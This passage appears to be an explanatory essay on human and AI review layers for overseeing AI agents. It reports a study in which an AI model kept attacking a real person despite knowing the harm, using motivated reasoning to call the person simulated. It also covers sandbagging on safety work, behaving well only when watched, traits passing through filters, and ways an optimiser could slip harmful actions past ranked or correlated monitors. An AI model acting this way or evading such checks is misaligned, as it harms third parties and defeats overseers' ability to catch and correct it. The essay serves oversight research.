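*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI researchers restarted the task from such a summary and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the agent's actions, so nobody could get hurt.

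When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A reviewer who questioned this agent could have received a truthful answer and still been wrong about what it would do next.

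Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. When asked, it mentioned in 90% of its responses that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many real programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that help to complete tasks. Such reasoning also makes review harder, because a reviewer reading it would find an apparently innocent explanation for a harmful act.

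They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, running each scenario several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

But these newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour rather than from recognising the test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests it would attack more often if attacking were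 easier.

### What makes human review work better

Breaking work into smaller pieces helps reviewers only up to a point. Claude Code's permission requests are about as small as a unit of work can be, and people review them badly. A better unit is the smallest piece whose purpose and effects a reviewer can judge, such as a repair to one component, presented with the reason for it and the state of the equipment. The reviewer then makes a few decisions that need thought instead of hundreds of routine ones. Someone still has to check how the pieces combine.

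A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading summary from the AI, they may miss the same harmful plans. Each should look at the underlying evidence and reach a verdict before hearing the other's. They also have to be different people. The fake accounts in the July incident were meant to make one agent's opinion look like several people's, which is harder to do where participants have to prove who they are.

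Reviewers also need time, and AI can use it up by producing more work. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. If three of the 99 programme committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read. Watching every video once would take almost 700 hours. STOC limits each author to five papers, partly to protect time for discussion. A company could similarly limit how much an AI submits in a day, or how many decisions a person makes before taking a break, although these limits add delay.

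Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse a change, and the refusal must still apply if the change is submitted to someone else. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of harmful submissions and their mistakes are independent. If an agent submits the same harmful change to ten reviewers who don't know about one another's decisions, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 65%. A shared record of refusals would help, as would a rule against resubmitting a rejected change under a new name.

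Reviewers also shouldn't have to prove that something is wrong before rejecting it. STOC allows them to turn down a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Under a similar rule, an engineer at the fusion plant could reject the maintenance plan because they couldn't work out what opening the valve would do, even if they didn't foresee the nut. The engineer would also reject some excellent plans that nobody could explain.

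## Can other AI systems do the processing?

An AI reviewer can read a million lines of code overnight, and it doesn't become careless after fifty permission requests. It may also understand plans that no engineer could follow. But an AI capable enough to judge a strong optimiser's plans may be hard to trust for the same reasons the optimiser is. Proposals for AI layers therefore try to reduce how much depends on any one system, or to build a reviewer that has nothing to gain from its verdicts.

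### Separate systems for planning and acting

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that has goals, makes plans and carries them out. He proposes an "open agency", in which different AI systems do these jobs. For a large project such as building a factory, it would work roughly like this:

1. People write the goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget, a rough sketch or examples of earlier projects. Several generative models, which produce varied outputs on request, each propose plans.
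2. Other systems compare and criticise the plans independently. Most plans go no further, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.
3. People choose a plan with the critics' help. Drexler writes of human guidance without saying exactly who makes this choice, but he expects people to keep directing the systems.
4. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a limited task, a schedule and a budget.
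5. Independent monitors follow the work, and their findings lead to changes in the plan.

Drexler thinks people already use AI this way for small jobs. A travel assistant suggests several trips, the user picks one, and the assistant books it. He sees no need for the arrangement in narrow tasks like driving or board games, where one agent can be both efficient and harmless.

Dividing the work makes plans easier to inspect. An agent that both plans and acts can keep its plan inside its own network, but a planner in an open agency has to write the plan down in a form that other systems can use. Small steps also give people more chances to stop the work.

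Even with this division, developers must still choose how to score each system. If they train the planner on how often the critics accept its plans, it has a control incentive over the critics' verdicts. And if the agents in step 4 follow the plan exactly, the results will still match whatever the planner predicted, including any side effects the plan was chosen to produce.

Critics of Drexler's approach have argued that a divided system would either be too weak to matter or contain one part so capable that it brings back the whole alignment problem. Drexler describes roles, any of which an arbitrarily capable model could fill. This answers the concern about weakness better than the concern about alignment, because a very capable planner could still do harm while planning. The same is true of davidad's architecture.

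### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. LawZero wants to use it as a guardrail that monitors other AI systems and blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main differences from ordinary training, the first of which is in the data. If an engineer's report states that a bridge is safe, the training data records that the engineer wrote this. The claim that the bridge is safe is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. The aim is for the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

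The other difference is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers can train it to predict consequences, but they can't choose one version over another because its answers led to better outcomes. The counterfactual oracle has a similar purpose, but it gets its rewards from live questions whose answers nobody reads, whereas Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset.

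If two forecasts of a share price, zero and 50, would each come true once published, Scientist AI can estimate the consequences of publishing each one. A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, then chooses between them, for example by picking the forecast that leads to less harm.

The guardrail compares the chance of some harm H if an answer goes out with the chance if it doesn't. It uses log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the answer if

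log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues write the rule for the predictor's own answers, but the same comparison works for another system's actions.

Log-odds measure relative increases in risk. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, a log-odds difference of 2.3. An action that raises it from 10% to 19% roughly doubles the odds, a difference of 0.75. With α = 1, the guardrail would block the first and permit the second, even though the second adds ten times as much expected harm. Designers who care about total harm would also need to limit the absolute increase in risk.

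Many small increases can also add up. Suppose α is 0.1 and 100 actions each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1. Together they multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget for each deployment, but leave the details to future work.

### Choosing the threshold

A simpler guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above a fixed percentage. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and the predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.1% for 9,000 of them, 2% for 800, 10% for 150 and 80% for 50. If its estimates are accurate on average, 80 of the actions are harmful, with 9, 16, 15 and 40 in the four groups respectively.

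| Block above | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 5% | 55 | 25 | 145 |
| 1% | 71 | 9 | 929 |

Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% stops 16 more harmful actions and 784 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if missing one harmful action does more harm than blocking 49 harmless ones, which may be true for a chemical plant but not for a travel assistant. The rule also depends on doing nothing being safe. If an agent is halfway through restarting a hospital's computers, blocking its next command may be riskier than allowing it.

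A predictor can be uncertain about how the world works as well as about what will happen. Suppose it is 90% confident in a theory that puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, and 10% confident in one that puts it at 30%. The average is about 3%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. Related research listed by Mila, the Quebec AI institute where LawZero started, derives risk bounds by searching for cautious but plausible theories. A guardrail using such a bound could use the 30% figure and block the action.

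Even the strictest setting in the table allows nine harmful actions among 9,000, and a strong optimiser whose objective favours those nine could choose one every time. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument, though they expect the design to resist some of them. This exclusion matters a great deal for a guardrail on other AI systems, because a strong optimiser may search for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

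### Could the predictor itself be dangerous?

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit. They prove that the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most

C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors were grouped so that the members of each group had about the same overall error, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

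The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. For R, they imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

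Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and its assumption of independence is doubtful. A predictor that underestimates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If one predictor in 1,000 had that blind spot, R would be at least about one in 1,000. They say that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar errors, but not finding them wouldn't prove that R is small.

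### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published a design and a safety argument, but no error rates for a working guardrail. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the safety argument, describes the guarantee as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The design also lacks a finished algorithm for converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, though Bengio and colleagues set out what it has to do.

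LawZero's *Research* page includes an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The researchers disturbed this activity while a model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from three families could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained, which could matter for safety. The experiment doesn't measure how well Scientist AI predicts harm.

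LawZero now has much more money to build the system. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the two governments committed C$300 million in September to pay for a Berlin office and computing capacity in Canada. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

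### Automated reviewers already in use

Less ambitious AI review systems are already in use. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic check that decides whether the assistant may run a command without asking the user. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged commands and clears most of them.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the system's first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands, and that the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

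These results look much better than those of the paid testers who rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but the two tests used different commands. The automatic check is a clearer improvement for users who had switched off permission requests. With a 17% miss rate, it could be less safe for someone who would have read every command carefully.

Agents that click around a computer screen seem harder to review. *OSGuard* (2026), a research benchmark, tests whether AI reviewers can sort an agent's actions into allowed, unsafe, and unrelated to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, following written instructions, got 60.2% right, compared with about 33% for random guessing. DeAction, a specialised reviewer built on the same model, got 58%, but it did better than the plain version on ordinary recordings of computer use.

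The most balanced reviewer in *OSGuard* did considerably better. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a reviewer finds with how often its alarms are right, was 0.85 for allowed actions but only 0.76 for unsafe ones. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume a good general model is a good reviewer.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

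Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first one missed, 5% get past both, so adding the second reviewer only halves the risk.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Developers who choose the most capable models as reviewers may therefore be choosing ones with similar blind spots.

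These were mostly test questions, and the pattern could be different for harmful plans. But an optimiser that has learned to get plans past one reviewer could benefit from any mistakes a second reviewer shares with the first, even if the two reviewers don't cooperate or know about each other.

### Traits that pass through a filter

A reviewer can also read an output correctly and still miss what it transmits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list in the right format, then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

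A harmful trait could pass the same way. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The model then wrote number lists, and the filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while copies trained on numbers from ordinary models almost never did.

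The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Training changes a model's internal settings, which slightly affects all its outputs, even lists of numbers. Training a second model from the same starting point to reproduce those outputs shifts its settings in a similar direction. This doesn't happen with a different starting point, and the trait usually failed to pass between different base models.

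A reviewer that only reads a plan doesn't learn from it, so the plan can't change the reviewer this way. But if a company trains its next reviewer on thousands of outputs from the agent it will review, and both started from the same model, the reviewer may pick up the agent's traits even if people have inspected every output and found nothing wrong.

### Work that is quietly left undone

Reviewers who check an agent's actions for harm may not notice that it could have done better. Suppose a model does worse work on safety research than on other tasks, without telling anyone. It might abandon a solution that works or report an obstacle that doesn't exist, and either would look like an ordinary failure.

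Developers could look for this by giving the model coding tasks that differ only in how the instructions describe them. For example, the model might complete 30% of the tasks when told the work is research on making AI more capable, but only 20% when told it is safety research.

A single task would reveal very little, because this model fails most tasks under both descriptions. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence takes about 300 tasks of each kind. No reviewer, however capable, can make that comparison while seeing one abandoned solution at a time.

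Underperformance like this would affect AI layers in two ways. A planner could hold back its best safe plan without submitting a harmful one. Reviewing another AI is also a kind of safety work, so a model that held back on safety research might also review less carefully than it could. Designers could test for that by planting faults for the reviewer to find and by describing the same review in different ways.

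### Different models, narrow roles and separate objectives

Drexler proposes making AI systems diverse to address the worry that they would work together against people. In an online reply to critics, Drexler pointed out that defectors already make large human conspiracies harder, and argued that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". The subliminal learning experiments give this some support, since a hidden trait mostly failed to pass between models with different starting points.

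Diversity helps less against shared mistakes, because AI systems can make the same mistake without cooperating. Models from rival companies have learned from many of the same books and web pages. Another post by Drexler argues that language models can easily play many different roles, but giving one model two sets of instructions leaves most of its blind spots in place.

Designers can measure how much a second reviewer adds by planting faults and counting those that both reviewers miss. In the earlier example, two reviewers each missed 10% of the faults, and 5% got past both. If the designers replaced the second reviewer with a weaker model that misses 20%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only 2% would get past both, so a company that picked reviewers by their individual scores would choose the worse pair.

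Giving a reviewer a narrow role limits what can influence it. Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's requests and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations of why a command is fine, so Claude can't persuade it to approve something. However, the check also misses honest explanations, and may block a command that a sentence of context would have justified.

The reviewers also need different objectives from the planner. If developers reward a reviewer when the factory opens on time, it gains from letting a bad plan through. If they reward it for each fault that people agree is real, it has a reason to look for faults, but also to persuade people that harmless details are faults. Developers can avoid this by planting faults in plans and rewarding the reviewer for finding them, because they already know what those faults are.

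Scientist AI would go furthest, since its training would never reward it for the outcomes of its verdicts. Buyers would have to trust the developer on much of this or inspect the training themselves. Bengio and colleagues say their formal version of this requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's answers alone.

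## What does a layer cost, and will it be kept?

A layer that works in tests does nothing if the people running the optimiser switch it off. In *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, the commenter who listed conditions for building AI safely also expected pressure to break them. The commenter wrote that there is "tremendous incentive" to use AI for tasks that extend over time and space, need an accurate model of the world, move faster than human oversight allows, or belong to fields that people struggle to understand.

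Layers handle long plans badly because the harm may appear months after a reviewer approved the plan. They also handle fast tasks badly, because there is no time to read anything, and reviewers can't judge plans in fields they don't understand. An optimiser with an accurate model of the world can predict what a reviewer will do, because that model includes the layer.

Participants in the thread also disagreed about how much labour AI would save if people checked its work. One expected AI to cut the labour of developing a fusion plant a thousandfold. If the project would otherwise take 1,000 person-years, that leaves one person-year for everything people still do, including review. The critic replied that just choosing between fusion designs takes more than 0.1% of the work, and doubted that careful checking would leave any saving. A tenfold cut would leave 100 person-years for people's work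 and would still be well worth it. But a company that accepts the smaller saving may have to compete with one that checks less.

### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both work out which action would do most to raise some quantity. An agent carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings. It has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road. Karnofsky thought AGI could work this way and that people should expect it to.

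The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would beat tools on speed and on learning. The speed argument uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. If people account for a share h of the total time, a faster AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/h. For example, if a person causes half of a trading system's delay, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed.

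Human layers add more delay than automatic ones. A program can check a trade against a spending limit in a fraction of a second, though it can't judge whether the trade makes sense. Speed is also risky. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012, as a case where people couldn't find the problem before the losses mounted.

People in the loop can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, people mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. But chess is an unusually bad case for human review. The program's objective, winning the game, is exactly what the player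 wants, so a person can contribute only better moves. Someone reviewing an AI's plan for a factory may be a worse engineer than the AI and still notice that the plan would poison a river.

Gwern argues that an AI gets better results if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough training the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

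Most of these choices are compatible with a layer. For example, an AI decides how long to think before there is any output to review. But a layer can slow down experiments in the outside world. An AI that runs 20 one-hour experiments, choosing each in light of the last, can finish in 20 hours. If each experiment needs an approval that arrives the next morning, the same work takes nearly three weeks. MONA has a related drawback, because its agents don't learn strategies that their overseers fail to appreciate.

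### How much people have handed over

Eleven years after Karnofsky's prediction, the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* gave him credit for partly foreseeing generative AI. But its author thought Gwern was winning, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as possible. One commenter observed that the new systems mostly followed instructions with common sense. Such a system would probably fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room. Such everyday good behaviour makes a layer look unnecessary, whether or not the system would behave as well on harder tasks.

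Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People also relied less on manual approval as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750.

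Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A user's instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The figures leave out automated sessions, and stronger models have come out since, so agents probably now run alone for longer.

The trend supports Gwern's view, but users still made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This is close to the reverse of Karnofsky's picture, in which the AI works out the plan and people carry it out. A Claude Code user mostly acts before the AI, not between the AI and the world. Choosing a sensible goal may prevent some harm, but it doesn't stop the AI from running a bad command. When the AI carries out its own plan, nothing breaks the link between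 what it predicted and what happens.

Anthropic's business customers still use layers. Using Claude, Anthropic estimated that 80% of their agents' actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which fits the incentive objection. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

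### A thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Full review takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, so it needs more than four full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, it costs $2,000 a day. If a program ranks the actions by risk and a person reviews only the riskiest 5%, the 50 reviews take 100 minutes and cost $100.

Reviewing only some actions can even catch more harmful ones than reviewing them all. Suppose people who review all 1,000 actions get careless and catch 30% of the harmful ones, while a person who reviews only the 50 ranked highest catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. If those 50 include 90% of all harmful actions, selective review catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the total.

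This assumes that the ranking is good and that the agent can't game it. If the ranking puts only a third of the harmful actions in the top 5%, selective review catches about 27% of them, slightly fewer than the careless reviewers. A program that ranks actions one at a time can also miss harm that several of them cause together. An optimiser that learned what gets flagged could keep its harmful actions in the other 95%, and selective review would catch none of them.

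A participant in the fusion-plant thread suggested that the robot call a human supervisor only when events stopped matching its simulation. This would catch a bolt that unexpectedly dissolves. But in the maintenance plan, the nut flies out of the window as the simulation predicts, so the robot would not call anyone.

Random checks are harder to game. Reviewing ten of the other 950 actions at random adds only 20 minutes a day, but each hidden harmful action has about a 1% chance of being reviewed. An agent that hid one such action every day would have a 50% chance of going about 65 days before a reviewer saw one.

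Designers could also require approval for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible (such as emailing a customer). At that rate, the agent in the example would take eight irreversible actions a day, and a person could review them all in 16 minutes. The rest could go ahead without approval, provided people would notice any harm in time to reverse it.

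### Removing a layer in stages

In Utah, regulators and companies have agreed in advance on how to reduce the review of an AI's decisions. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, so a licensed clinician has to approve an AI's recommendation before it reaches the pharmacy. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a trial. In an earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The state made exceptions for that pilot to its laws on licensing, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, among others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

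In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI chooses a treatment. Only creams and other topical treatments are open to it, and anything else goes to a clinician, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports. A radio station's report, V101.1's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026), describes three stages:

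1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month and handles every case involving side effects or a request for more help.

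To move to the next stage, Nolla needs a 95% agreement rate with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

After the first stage, the physician is no longer a layer for most prescriptions. A physician who reads a case a week later can change the treatment and warn the company, but can't stop the patient from using the first tube of cream. This delay is reasonable for acne, since the wrong cream usually does little lasting damage and patients can message a physician at any time. It would be reckless for a drug whose first dose could kill someone.

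### What evidence would justify less review

A small trial can't rule out rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without one. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could help a great deal if those cases resembled real patients.

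The agreement test is better at detecting common mistakes. If physicians would agree with a system 90% of the time in the long run, the system would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 prescriptions, each for a different patient. But the test gives a small disagreement about a prescription's strength the same weight as a dangerous error.

How people count disagreements also matters. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic would fail a 95% test like Nolla's by the first count but pass it by the second. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, though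 the state has begun an independent review.

Feedback from reviewers can also encourage a company to loosen its system. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious, or about nine in every 100 requests. The first physician also questioned six or seven approvals per 100 requests. A co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doctors can see both kinds of mistake while they read every case. When they read only a tenth of cases, as Doctronic plans for its second phase, patients will still complain about refusals, but a wrong approval may go unnoticed until it hurts someone.

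Reviewing more cases doesn't help if the failure is deliberate. A system could pass the first stage perfectly by behaving well while a physician had to approve its output, then behave differently afterwards. There is no evidence that Nolla's AI does this, and it could do little harm while it can only prescribe topical treatments. Before reducing review of a more powerful optimiser, people would need to know how it behaves when it can't tell whether anyone will check. They could learn some of this by letting it act without approval in a test environment that it can't distinguish from real use. They would also have to keep reviewing random cases after each stage, in case its behaviour changed when the approvals stopped.

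In Utah's pilot, patients are more likely than the AI to make the system fail on purpose, since someone who wants a drug can lie to get it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents. But outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to defeat the system, and a lack of incidents with honest patients is weak evidence of how it would handle patients who lie.

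Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that developers should measure risks such as invented facts and unpredictable answers before deployment. In his view, companies currently set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and start operating with a promise to study performance later. He would prefer national standards and a form of licence for medical AI. The stages partly address this criticism, because a system whose every prescription needs a physician's approval is in a similar position to a trainee doctor. But they don't establish who should decide whether 95% agreement is enough. They also don't make companies move quickly, since Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after its partnership with the state began.

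### Law, liability and company rules

A law can keep a layer in place even when a company would rather remove it, but officials can waive the law. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state let the pilot continue, but it set up a joint working group with the board and involved some board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

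Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep checking. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law expert at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract murky about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

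Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 80% of harmful prescriptions, and each harmful prescription that gets through costs the company $50,000. The review saves the company money if more than one prescription in 20,000 is harmful. Below that rate, a company that considers only its own costs will stop reviewing. Liability also works poorly for disasters that cost far more than the company owns. A company with $10 million in assets can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent that disaster than to prevent one costing $10 million.

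The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve every output. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027, which gives companies more time to form working habits without them.

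Anthropic argues against mandatory approval of every action, which it expects to slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It recommends asking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands supports its case against mandatory approval, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone watching for these problems may not notice a harmful action, and interrupting is too late if the damage is already done.

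Companies keep some layers that the law doesn't require. Many companies require a manager to approve large payments, because a mistake would cost them money. A company has less reason to pay for a check that mainly protects other people, such as someone standing outside the window when the nut flies out.

### Pressure from both sides

In the short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023), an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, proposed that AI systems ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them before accepting their approval.

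The proposal depends on the model enforcing this rule on itself. An optimiser with aims its designers didn't intend could decide that an action wasn't consequential, or teach a misleading lesson. Schulman worried mainly that people would have strong incentives to give AI more decisions, even if the most powerful systems do what people intend, because companies run by AI may be much faster and easier to manage than companies run by people. He expected a lot of pressure to drop the approval rule because it slows things down.

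He considered the opposite pressure a more serious flaw in his idea. Once regulators get involved, people in many jobs may lobby for rules that stop AI from doing their work. He compared this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. An approval rule could therefore survive where it protects jobs but prevents little harm, while companies remove it from fast, complex work where harm is more likely.

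Both pressures would affect the definition of "consequential". If each approval takes 30 minutes of teaching and questions, a reviewer with 100 minutes a day can review only three actions. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the definition would have to exclude nearly all of them. A company would want to exclude the actions that slow it down most, which may include some of the riskiest, because those take the longest to explain.
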